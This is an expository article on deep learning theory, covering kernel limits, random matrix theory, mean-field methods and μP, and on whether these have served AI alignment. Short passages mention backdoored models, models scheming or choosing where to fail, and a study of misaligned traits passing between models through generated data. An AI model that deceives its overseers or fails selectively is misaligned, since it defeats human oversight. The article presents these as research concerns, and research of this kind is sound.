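# Random matrices, kernel limits and statistical mechanics as tools of deep learning theory, and their use for AI alignment

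## The four tools and what would count as use for alignment

Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically how neural networks learn. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, hundreds of billions of them in the largest networks. Nobody can follow each number through training, so theorists borrow methods from probability and from the physics of large systems, where many interacting parts often follow simpler rules than a few do. Four have become standard: infinite-width limits, dynamical mean-field theory, random matrix theory and stochastic differential equations. All four work well on simplified networks, but how far they carry over to the networks people use and whether they have helped make AI systems safer are separate questions, and the answers vary considerably from case to case.

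### Networks and training

A layered network passes its input, a list of numbers, through a series of layers made up of neurons. A neuron that receives the numbers x₁, …, xₙ multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products to get h = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and outputs φ(h), where φ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer takes these outputs as its input, and the last layer's outputs are the network's output. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it.

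Training begins with random initialization, in which the weights are usually drawn from a bell curve. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data, for example by the average squared gap between output and correct answer. Gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights together, L is the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the whole procedure is visible, and an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient. The obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the interactions.

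The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines AI alignment as developing AI systems that operate according to people's goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. This is difficult because a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a setting that its training did not cover.

### Why very wide networks are simpler

A box with 100 gas particles is harder to describe than a room full of air, as Jamie Simon, a physicist by training, pointed out in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research. With 100 particles, a physicist has to track 100 positions and velocities, but with 10²⁰, one short law relates pressure, volume and temperature. In a neural network, width corresponds to the number of particles.

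Before training, a neuron's total input h is the sum of n terms, each a random weight times an input. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ²/n, then h has mean zero and variance σ²(x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n, which is σ² times the average squared input and does not grow with n. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is approximately Gaussian, whatever distribution the weights came from. If the weights instead had variance one, a neuron with 10,000 inputs of size one would get a total of typical size 100, and the next layer, if equally wide, would multiply that by 100 again. The typical size of the initial weights therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

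As a network's layers grow wider without bound, it approaches a simpler system, its infinite-width limit, which a theorist can describe with a few averages per layer instead of tracking individual neurons. Real networks are finite, and the corrections typically shrink in proportion to one over the width. Simon puts the width of a typical large language model at about 10,000. Many theorists treat practical networks as slightly noisy approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. A general benefit of finite size that could not be obtained any other way would refute it.

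The same Gaussian argument leads to kernels. Send two inputs, x and x′, through the same random weights. The two totals form a pair of Gaussian numbers, and the covariance between them is σ² times the average of the products xⱼx′ⱼ. When the inputs resemble each other, the neuron responds to both in much the same way and the covariance is high. When they have nothing in common it is near zero. The covariance thus works as a similarity score, and a kernel K(x, x′) is a function of this kind: it scores how alike two inputs are. (Formally, K must be symmetric, and a table of its scores for any set of inputs must have no negative eigenvalues.)

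Given a kernel K and m training examples, the prediction for a new input x is f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ), with coefficients a that make f reproduce the known answers. Suppose there are two training examples with answers +1 and −1, each with a score of 1 against itself and 0 against the other. The coefficients are then +1 and −1, so a new input that scores 0.8 against the first example and 0.1 against the second gets the prediction 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Training in some very wide networks reduces to this sort of calculation, with the neural tangent kernel, which is formed from the network's gradients, as the score.

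### Phases and self-consistent averages

Statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections, contributes the idea of a phase. *Learning About Learning* (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues, 2026), an introduction for physics students, starts from a magnet made of many tiny spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Each spin is pulled towards the average direction m of all the others, so m must satisfy m = tanh(Jm/T), where J is the strength of the pull and T the temperature. Above T = J the only solution is m = 0, and the material is not magnetic. Below it, two more solutions appear, one up and one down, and they grow quickly as T falls. The upward solution is m ≈ 0.53 at T = 0.9J and m ≈ 0.96 at T = 0.5J. Here m is the order parameter, the measured number whose change marks the passage from one phase to another. To explain a sudden change in a network during training, a theorist looks for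 a similar number.

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) extends the magnet calculation to systems that change over time. As in the magnet, neurons in a very wide layer influence one another only through averages over the layer, so one typical neuron in an average field can represent all of them. But these averages change during training, and a neuron's present state depends on their past values, so theorists must solve for the whole history of the averages instead of a single number m. They guess a history, work out how a typical neuron would respond to it, compute the averages that many such neurons would produce, and repeat until the computed history matches the guess. The result describes wide networks whose internal features change during training.

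### Noise in the data and noise in the training

Random matrix theory deals with large tables of random numbers, and above all with their spectrum, the set of eigenvalues or singular values. The result that recurs most often is the Marchenko–Pastur law of 1967. In its simplest setting, the data are pure noise, with n samples of p independent numbers, each with mean zero and variance one. The true covariance matrix is the identity, so all its eigenvalues equal 1, but the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix computed from the samples spread out. As p and n grow with the ratio γ = p/n fixed, these eigenvalues fill the band from λ₋ = (1−√γ)² to λ₊ = (1+√γ)². Inside the band, their density at x is √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πγx).

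With 250 measurements on each of 1,000 samples, γ = 0.25, √γ = 0.5, and the band runs from 0.25 to 2.25. One direction in the data appears to have more than twice the average variance, and another a quarter of it, although every direction has the same true variance. The band narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21 with a hundred samples per dimension, and widens to between 0 and 4 with one. When there are more dimensions than samples, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero.

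The law describes the eigenvalues that noise alone would produce. Researchers call this band the bulk. An eigenvalue well outside it, an outlier, is evidence of real structure. The edges of the bulk are slightly blurred in matrices of finite size, so an eigenvalue just past the edge is weak evidence. Data with no outliers may still contain structure, because a hidden direction has to exceed a certain strength before its eigenvalue leaves the bulk. The same comparison works on a network's weights, which are pure noise at initialization.

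Stochastic differential equations (SDEs) describe a different source of noise, the random choice of training examples at each step. Engineers usually compute the gradient on a small random batch, so each step follows the true gradient plus a random error. Because this error sums contributions from many examples, a Gaussian is a natural first model for it, and when the steps are small, continuous motion approximates them. The resulting equation has a deterministic term and a random one, dθ = −∇L(θ)dt + √η C(θ)^½ dW, where C is the covariance of the batch error, dW is a random increment, and the learning rate η scales the noise.

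### From disordered metals to neural networks

These methods came to machine learning largely through the study of spin glasses, metals in which the pull between two spins varies at random from pair to pair, so that the spins freeze into one of many disordered arrangements. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts how the theory of these materials proved useful although the materials themselves have no practical use. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield proposed choosing the pulls so that the arrangements into which a network settles are stored memories. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky then used spin-glass methods to calculate how many memories such a network can hold. The physicist Marc Mézard judged in Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024) that this work gave the whole approach a solid base. Elizabeth Gardner extended the analysis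 in 1988 with the replica method, a spin-glass technique for averaging over random disorder. Geoffrey Hinton built on Hopfield's network to make one that learns the characteristic features of its data, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) announced that Hopfield and Hinton would share that year's Nobel Prize in Physics.

Hopfield's storage estimate is an example of average-case reasoning, which all four tools use. His network stores P random patterns of ±1 on N neurons by setting the weight between neurons i and j to the sum of the products ξᵢξⱼ over all patterns, divided by N. When the network recalls one pattern, each neuron receives the correct signal, of size 1, plus interference from the other patterns. The interference is a sum of about NP random terms of size 1/N, so it is Gaussian with variance P/N. A neuron takes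 the wrong value when the interference opposes the signal and is larger than 1. With 1,000 neurons, this happens to fewer than one neuron in a thousand for 100 patterns and to about five in a thousand for 150, which is close to Hopfield's estimate of the limit. Caprioti and colleagues add that above 0.138N patterns the first errors can cause many more, and recall fails.

This capacity depends heavily on the patterns being random. If three patterns agree with one another on 80% of the neurons, then wherever one differs from the other two, the interference from those two has size 1.2 and outweighs the correct signal. Three badly or maliciously chosen patterns can therefore spoil a memory that would hold more than a hundred random ones.

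An average over random draws is informative about a single system when all large draws are nearly alike. For example, two noise matrices of the same large size have almost the same top eigenvalue, near the edge of the Marchenko–Pastur band. But some properties are specific to one network. An average over random networks can't show whether a given company's model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda, warns that safety arguments based on average-case behaviour offer little assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. Elsewhere, UK AISI describes the worse possibility that a capable enough model could choose where to fail, whereas standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random. An error rate of one in a thousand is tolerable if the errors fall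 at random, but much less so if the model saves them for the task that matters most.

### What safety researchers want from a theory

Even so, there is demand for a theory of averages. UK AISI asks in its agenda which few large-scale variables describe a training run, what phases the run can end up in, and whether equations for these variables could forecast the outcome. Its examples of such variables include the spectra of weight matrices. The hope is that developers could predict when a model is likely to start scheming (pursuing its own aims while concealing them from its overseers) and step in before the harm and expense. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, goes further and argues that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how data shape a network's internal structure and, through it, the network's behaviour on new inputs.

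In April 2026, Simon and 13 co-authors made the most explicit offer by theorists to help with AI safety. They expect a theory of deep learning to emerge, which they call learning mechanics, and they count "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among its goals. They argue that governments can hardly regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory would identify the variables worth describing. They also want to help mechanistic interpretability, the effort to find the internal mechanisms behind a trained network's behaviour. That field relies on working assumptions, for instance that concepts correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, and a theory of training could show when these hold. Finally, they argue that even if AI systems come to understand deep learning before people do, people who want to supervise those systems will need a theory that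 humans can follow.

These are hopes, since the successes that Simon and colleagues list are in engineering, such as better training settings for large models. They concede that their theory is further than interpretability from a model's goals and personality. *Quick Paper Review*, a response on the Alignment Forum, disputes how useful even the engineering results have been. Simon told Imbue that he is never quite sure how much to make regulation a central motivation for his work.

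### Four questions for every case

Ten attempts to apply the tools show how much of this has come true. Five concern the ordinary behaviour of networks and five a problem in alignment. The same four questions apply to all ten.

A number that theorists predicted before an experiment counts for more than a curve whose constants they fitted to the experiment's data afterwards.

The evidence for a tool depends on which networks researchers tested it on. Many derivations assume two layers, Gaussian inputs or training in very small steps, and success in those settings is weak evidence about a language model.

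How well did it do? The size of the error matters, and so do the conditions under which the prediction broke down.

A tool counts as used for alignment if someone working on an alignment problem ran the method, built an experiment on it or relied on its result in an argument about a particular risk. A paragraph about safety in a paper's introduction does not count, and neither does a shared vocabulary of phases and transitions. A negative result can count, for example if a calculation showed that a detection method must fail below a certain signal strength and researchers changed their plans because of it.

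## Very wide networks as kernel methods

The first case is the claim that training a very wide network amounts to a kernel calculation. It began in the 1990s, when Radford Neal showed that a network with random weights and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) approaches a Gaussian random function as that layer widens. By 2018 theorists had extended the result to deep networks and to training, and could calculate the predictions of a trained, infinitely wide network without running the training. The formulas have no adjustable constants, so experiments could show fairly clearly where they hold.

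### Random networks before training

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extended Neal's result to many layers. The extension starts from the previous section's covariance between a first-layer neuron's totals for two inputs, here called K₁(x, x′). The weights have variance σ²/n and are now Gaussian.

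Now hold the first layer's outputs fixed for a moment. A neuron in the second layer adds up Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so its totals for x and x′ are exactly Gaussian, and their covariance is σ² times the average of φ(hⱼ(x))φ(hⱼ(x′)) over the first-layer neurons j. That average depends on the random first layer. But it runs over n independent neurons, so as n grows it settles at its expected value, whatever the draw. The same step works for every further layer:

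Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = σ² E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where u and v are a Gaussian pair with variances Kₗ(x, x) and Kₗ(x′, x′) and covariance Kₗ(x, x′). The network's outputs on any finite set of inputs are therefore jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process.

When φ replaces negative numbers with zero and σ² = 2, the expectation has a closed form. The variance stays the same from layer to layer, and a correlation c between two inputs becomes [√(1−c²) + (π − arccos c)c]/π in the next layer. Two inputs with c = 0 have correlation 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation approaches 1 with depth, so very deep random networks respond to all inputs in nearly the same way.

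The two papers differ in how they take the limit. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinite one after another, while Matthews and colleagues let them all grow together, which is closer to what an engineer does when widening a network. Conditioning the Gaussian process on training examples gives a prediction for new inputs, and it is the prediction one gets by training only the last layer and leaving the rest random. (The same process, read as a prior over functions, returns in a later argument about scheming models.)

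### The neural tangent kernel

In practice engineers train all the layers. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what happens then. Take a network with output f(x) and the squared loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and make the steps of gradient descent so small that training becomes continuous motion. The parameters follow

dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. By the chain rule, the output on any input x follows

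df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Θ, the neural tangent kernel, assigns a score to each pair of inputs. The score is high if the same small changes to the parameters would raise the output on both. Correcting an error on one training example changes the outputs on other inputs in proportion to their scores with that example. This is exact for a network of any width, but Θ depends on the parameters, which change during training.

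In a very wide network, each parameter needs to move only slightly during training. Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x), where every aⱼ and every entry of wⱼ starts as a Gaussian of variance one. Moving aⱼ by a small amount δ changes the output by roughly δ/√n. If training has to change the output by about 1 and all n neurons shift it in the same direction, then n·δ/√n = 1, so δ = 1/√n. At width 10,000, each parameter moves by about 0.01, from a starting size of about 1.

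The same counting gives the error of the first-order expansion f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀). The omitted second-order term sums n contributions of size δ²/√n, giving 1/√n, or 0.01 in the example. The kernel also hardly changes, because it is an average over neurons whose contributions each shift by about 0.01. In the limit of infinite width, Θ stays constant throughout training, and the network behaves as a model that is linear in its parameters, though not in its inputs.

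In deeper networks the weights between two hidden layers number n² and each moves even less, by about 1/n. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured both rates in networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 handwritten digits. These tiny movements still matter together. A 2026 forum post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, describes the limit as one where only the last layer's weights change noticeably, but the formula that Jacot and colleagues derived for the kernel shows that the lower layers learn too:

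Θₗ₊₁ = Θₗ·K̇ₗ₊₁ + Kₗ₊₁.

Here K̇ is given by the earlier recursion with φ replaced by its derivative. The term Kₗ₊₁ comes from the top layer, and the other term comes from all the layers below. For the network above with σ² = 2, an input's score against itself grows by the same amount with every layer, so each layer contributes equally.

### Solving the training equation

When Θ is constant, the training errors follow a linear differential equation. Let r be the vector of errors on the training examples, and let Θ now stand for the matrix of scores between those examples. Then dr/dt = −ηΘr, so r(t) = e^(−ηΘt) r(0). Each eigenvector of the matrix is a pattern of errors across the examples, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−ηλt) by time t.

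Suppose two training photographs are nearly alike, so that each scores 0.505 against itself and 0.495 against the other. The table has eigenvalue 1 for their shared error and 0.01 for the difference between their errors. With η = 1, the shared error falls to 0.7% of its starting value by time 5, while the difference is still at 95%. If both photographs show cats, with the answer +1, the network has nearly finished learning by then. If one shows a cat and the other a dog, with answers +1 and −1, the outputs (starting from zero) have only reached about +0.05 and −0.05, and they take until time 500 to get as close to the right answers as the outputs for two cats were at time 5. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, since the slow patterns are typically the noisier ones.

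After long training, the network's output f(x) on a new input x is the previous section's kernel prediction with Θ as the score, plus a random term that comes from the initial weights. This term is zero on the training examples and averages to zero over many random initializations.

Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 that ordinary gradient descent stays within about 1/√n of the linear model if the learning rate is below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. In the example, this limit is 1.98. Engineers often use learning rates above the limit.

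### The tests

In the first experiments, Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues on 512 handwritten MNIST digits: 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to learn a function lying along the second eigenvector. In theory, a network should approach this target in a straight line at an exponential rate, and the wider networks came closer to doing so. The narrower ones learned faster than predicted because their kernels grew during training, which the theory leaves out.

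In 2019 Lee and colleagues compared networks with their linear versions. With five hidden layers of width 2,048 and 256 photographs of horses and planes, the linear model closely tracked the loss, the outputs on single images and even single weights. They also reported strong agreement for a wide residual network, a type then popular in computer vision, trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in the linear regime. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) points to a weakness in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the real network seems to have reached somewhat less than 80% accuracy on its training data and a gap in test accuracy opens towards the end. The 2019 paper also found that the mismatch grows with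 the size of the dataset, although more width can offset it.

Matching a network's early training is easier than matching its final accuracy. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, devised the first efficient way to compute the exact kernel of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and whose width is the number of filters per layer. They compared trained networks of 1,024 filters per layer with infinitely wide ones on CIFAR-10, leaving out extras such as data augmentation. Half of the architectures included pooling, which averages each filter's response over the whole image before the last layer. These are the test accuracies:

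| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43%, about ten points above the best earlier result for a fixed kernel, one whose measure of similarity doesn't change during training. But depth helped the networks much more than the kernels, and the best network was six points ahead of the best kernel. The paper concluded that finite width has benefits and that theory in this regime probably can't fully explain why neural networks succeed.

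With very little data, kernels can beat trained networks. Arora (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, reported that a convolutional kernel beat ResNet-34, a standard image network, by 1 to 3 percentage points when trained on 10 to 640 images. A likely reason is that the kernel has no noise from random initial weights.

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) tested that explanation on CIFAR-10. For networks without convolution, the kernel was more accurate than a single network, at 58.3% against 46.2%. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different random starts gave 58.1%, so random starts accounted for nearly the whole difference. For convolutional networks with pooling, the same averaging gave 85.2%, far above the kernel's 77.0%, so the networks had learned something that the kernel had not. The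 linear version of the pooling network reached only about 70%. Its eigenvalues are so unequal that it still had not fitted the training images after more than ten million steps, which is the slow dog-and-cat pattern on a large scale.

Wide networks also stopped matching their kernels when trained with large learning rates or with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), both common in practice. In convolutional networks without pooling, weight decay combined with early stopping raised accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, while the kernel reached 66.8%.

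Which of two methods has the lower test error can depend on the size of the dataset, so *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) measured how quickly test error falls as data grow. The experiments used up to hundreds of thousands of images of dogs and horses, with initial weights scaled so that the network would become exactly the kernel method at infinite width. Test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel computed from the finite network's initial gradients. Halving the error therefore takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the finite-width kernel, so the network's advantage grows with the dataset.

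Changing the width to 16 or 1,024 filters left the network's exponent near 0.28. A learning rate three times higher gave 0.333 and one ten times lower gave 0.262, both still better than the kernels. When Vyas and colleagues held the training set at 4,000 images and kept widening the network, its accuracy first improved and then declined towards the kernel's, consistent with the limit theorem. They explain the mismatch at practical sizes by noting that the theorem applies when width is much larger than the number of training examples, whereas in nearly all real tasks it is much smaller.

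This apparent benefit of finite size counts against this particular limit but doesn't refute the Discretization Hypothesis, because other ways of scaling the weights and learning rates let features change at infinite width too.

### Why the limit fails

A hidden neuron's response to an image is a feature. In the kernel limit, training changes each neuron's response by a vanishing amount, so the network keeps its initial random features and the last layers only recombine them. If a label depends on a single property of the input, training may make the neurons more responsive to that property when the weights can change freely, but a fixed kernel measures the similarity between inputs in the same way whatever the labels are.

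Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that width is only one way to get there. They gave the name lazy training to any run in which a model stays close to its linear approximation, and traced it to the scale of the output. A model with one parameter is enough to see why. Let f(θ) = α(θ² − 1), start at θ = 1, where the output is 0, and train it to output 1. With α = 1 the parameter has to go to 1.41, and the slope of f changes by 41% on the way. With α = 100 it stops at 1.005 and the slope changes by half a percent. Training is lazy when the number

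κ = (distance from the target) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1. It is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.005 for α = 100.

In a network with one hidden layer, the factor in front of the sum over neurons plays the role of α. With a factor of 1/√n the network becomes lazy as it widens, while with 1/n its neurons keep moving. Chizat and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the outputs of a separate network with three neurons. Networks with small initial weights turned their neurons towards the directions of those three neurons. Lazy networks also fitted the training data but did not find these directions, and with 100-dimensional inputs their test error rose as the initial scale grew. Convolutional image networks also lost accuracy when made lazy. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*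 describes a similar test on two standard image networks, widened six and seven times, which found a large gap in test performance between the lazy and ordinary regimes.

### Fine-tuning

Kernel theory assumes that a network's features stay fixed during training, which is less of a limitation for a pretrained language model because it has already learned its features. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts such a model to a task, may also move its weights very little. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked why a model with a hundred million parameters can be fine-tuned on a couple of dozen examples without overfitting. They computed the tangent kernel from the gradients at the pretrained weights, and counted fine-tuning as kernel behaviour if the output changes linearly at each step and the gradients stay close to their initial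 values.

On 14 language tasks, the kernel did well only with a meaningful prompt. To judge whether a film review is positive, for instance, one can append "This is" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Pretraining trains the model to fill in blanks, so its first answers are nearly right and its weights barely need to move. The alternative is to attach a new output layer for the task, which starts from random numbers and makes large errors at first. When the kernel did well on a prompted task, it could often describe the course of fine-tuning too.

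Engineers mostly train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. Early in training and at a small learning rate, Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, so only the sign of each gradient entry matters. Malladi and colleagues proved that the kernel for this regime is ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)). The result covers only early training, and concurrent work by Littwin and Yang found that no kernel describes Adam in general at large batch sizes. Malladi and colleagues also ran their tests on classification tasks and models that fill in blanks, a setting quite different from the long fine-tuning runs behind a modern chat assistant.

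The kernel view gives alignment researchers a way to reason about the side effects of fine-tuning, where developers train a model on a limited set of conversations and want to know how its behaviour changes elsewhere. In the linear picture, a step on example x′ changes the output on any other prompt x by −η·K(x, x′) times the error signal on x′. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) follows this influence step by step and lets the kernel change during training, which avoids the assumption most likely to fail, that the kernel stays fixed. The paper uses this approach to explain why preference training, which pushes a model towards the better of two answers, can make both less likely. Because the answers resemble each other, lowering the probability of the worse one also lowers that of the better one, and the lost probability goes to whatever the model already favoured.

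### Tracing an output to its training data

A kernel prediction is a sum over training examples, so one can calculate how much each example contributed. In the small case from the previous section, the second example lowered the prediction from 0.8 to 0.7. With a kernel that approximates a model well, one could similarly identify which documents contributed to a harmful answer, without retraining the model once for each document.

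TRAK, a method that Park and colleagues published in 2023, applies this to large trained networks. It takes the gradient of the output at the final weights for every training example, and compresses each gradient by a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products that make up a kernel. It then treats the network as a linear classifier on the compressed gradients g. The influence of example xᵢ on the output for x is

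g(x)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g(xᵢ) (1 − pᵢ),

where G stacks the gradients of all the examples and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on xᵢ. The matrix in the middle discounts directions that many examples share, and the last factor makes an example matter less if the model already handles it with confidence. To reduce noise the method averages over several trained models, which is hard to do with a model that cost a fortune to train once.

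One can check such scores by removing some of the data, retraining, and comparing the actual change with the predicted one. Simon and colleagues count data attribution among the practical gains that theory has begun to support. The main weakness for alignment is that the approximation describes small changes around the finished model. If a document early in training helped create features that later documents relied on, gradients taken at the end do not capture that effect.

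### Subliminal learning

The most direct use of the first-order expansion for alignment is in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. The student, a copy of the original model fine-tuned on those numbers, acquired the trait, although the numbers contained no mention of it. Misaligned traits spread in the same way. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

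Their theorem concerns a single small step, and the core of it fits in a few lines. Teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes a small step d that lowers some loss L, the one that instils the trait, so d = −ε∇L(θ₀). On an arbitrary input x this changes the teacher's output by about J(x)d, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The student trains to imitate the teacher's outputs on such inputs under squared loss, and its first step is therefore s = η Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x)d. The overlap between the two steps is

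d · s = η Σₓ ‖J(x)d‖²,

a sum of squares, which can't be negative. And since d points down the slope of L, a student that imitates the teacher on any inputs at all, numbers included, moves in a direction that lowers L or leaves it unchanged to first order.

The student and teacher must start from the same weights. Otherwise their derivatives differ, the squares become products of two different quantities, and the sum can have either sign. This agrees with the failure to transmit traits between different base models. The theorem gives only the direction of the first step, not the strength of the effect after thousands of steps. It needs neither infinite width nor a constant kernel, so the failures on CIFAR-10 don't affect it. Removing suspicious content may therefore not be enough for developers who train models on the output of other models. They also need to know which model produced the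 data and what it has in common with the one in training.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had tended to picture a network as building up its structure slowly during training. In the linear regime of the kernel limit, everything is in some sense there at the start and training only perturbs the weights, so he concluded that one should at least check that an alignment method works in that regime. He did not think the regime described real networks, since in practice there are many data points relative to the width and taking many gradient steps is valuable. He would treat a method that worked for the kernel limit but not for neural networks in general as only a suggestive hint.

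## Networks that learn features in the wide limit, and the transfer of training settings

A network's features keep changing during training, however large its width n, if its output is multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/√n. This limit, called the rich regime, led to the best-known practical result of deep learning theory, a way to choose a large model's training settings by experimenting on a small one.

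### Dividing by the width

Take the previous section's network with one hidden layer and change only the factor in front:

f(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x).

By the same counting as before, moving every parameter by δ now changes the output by about n·δ/n = δ. At any width, then, each parameter must move by about 1, as much as its starting size, to change the output by 1. The starting output is a sum of n random terms divided by n, so it has size 1/√n, and an infinitely wide network outputs zero for every input before training.

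Such a network is an average over its neurons, and their order does not matter, so the distribution of weights (a, w) across neurons describes the whole network. During training, each neuron's weights change according to their current values and the errors on the training examples. Those errors depend only on the average, so a theorist can track the distribution instead of individual neurons. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) studied training this way in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*. Simon and colleagues credit two other groups with the same idea at about the same time, one of them Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach.

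Networks with several hidden layers took longer to analyze because each layer needs its own scaling. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered every rule that sets a layer's multiplier, its initial variance and the learning rate to some power of the width n. They summarized each rule by a number r, where features change by about n^(−r) during training. As the width grows, this change explodes if r is negative and stays about the same size if r = 0. The kernel limit has r = ½, which gives the 1/√n of the previous section, so the change in features vanishes. Any rule under which the output changes during training without exploding gives either a kernel method or a network that learns features. Maximal update parameterization (μP) is the rule that lets every layer change as much as possible without exploding.

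### The exponents of μP

One can derive μP's exponents from a network with no nonlinearity at all, an example that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used in *Tensor Programs V*. The input x is a single number. The first layer multiplies it by n weights U to produce n features, and the second layer adds up the features with n weights V, so f(x) = (V·U)x. Set x = 1. One step of gradient descent, with learning rates η_U and η_V for the two layers, gives

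U′ = U + η_U θV and V′ = V + η_V θU,

where θ is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The new output is

V′·U′ = V·U + η_V θ(U·U) + η_U θ(V·V) + η_U η_V θ²(U·V).

In the standard setup, no single learning rate suits both layers. The entries of U have variance 1 and those of V have variance 1/n, so U·U ≈ n and V·V ≈ 1. With both learning rates equal to 1, a single step moves the output by about nθ, or 10,000θ at width 10,000. Lowering the common learning rate to 1/n prevents this large change in the output, but then each feature changes by only θ/n^1.5, a millionth of θ at that width, and the first layer practically stops learning.

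Now let the entries of V have size n^(−p) and impose three requirements.

1. Each feature should change by about θ. The change is η_U θVⱼ, so η_U = n^p.
2. Together, these changes should move the output by about θ. They move it by η_U θ(V·V) = n^p · n · n^(−2p) θ = n^(1−p) θ, so p = 1.
3. The change in V should also move the output by about θ. It moves it by η_V θ(U·U) = η_V nθ, so η_V = 1/n.

The second-layer weights therefore start with variance 1/n² instead of 1/n, and the learning rates are n for the first layer and 1/n for the second. At width 10,000 the output starts at about 0.01, and one step moves it by about 2θ, as at any other large width.

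In a network of width n, a weight matrix between two hidden layers receives features of size 1 from below and error signals from above, which have size 1/n because they pass back through the small final weights. A gradient step changes the next layer's summed inputs by η · (1/n) times a sum of n squared features, which is about η, so the learning rate η can stay the same at every width. Adam moves each weight by about η. A neuron with n inputs adds up n such changes, so its learning rate must shrink as 1/n, while a first-layer neuron has a fixed number of inputs and needs no correction.

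| Weights | Initial variance in μP | Learning rate, plain gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | constant | n | constant |
| Between hidden layers | 1/n | constant | 1/n |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |

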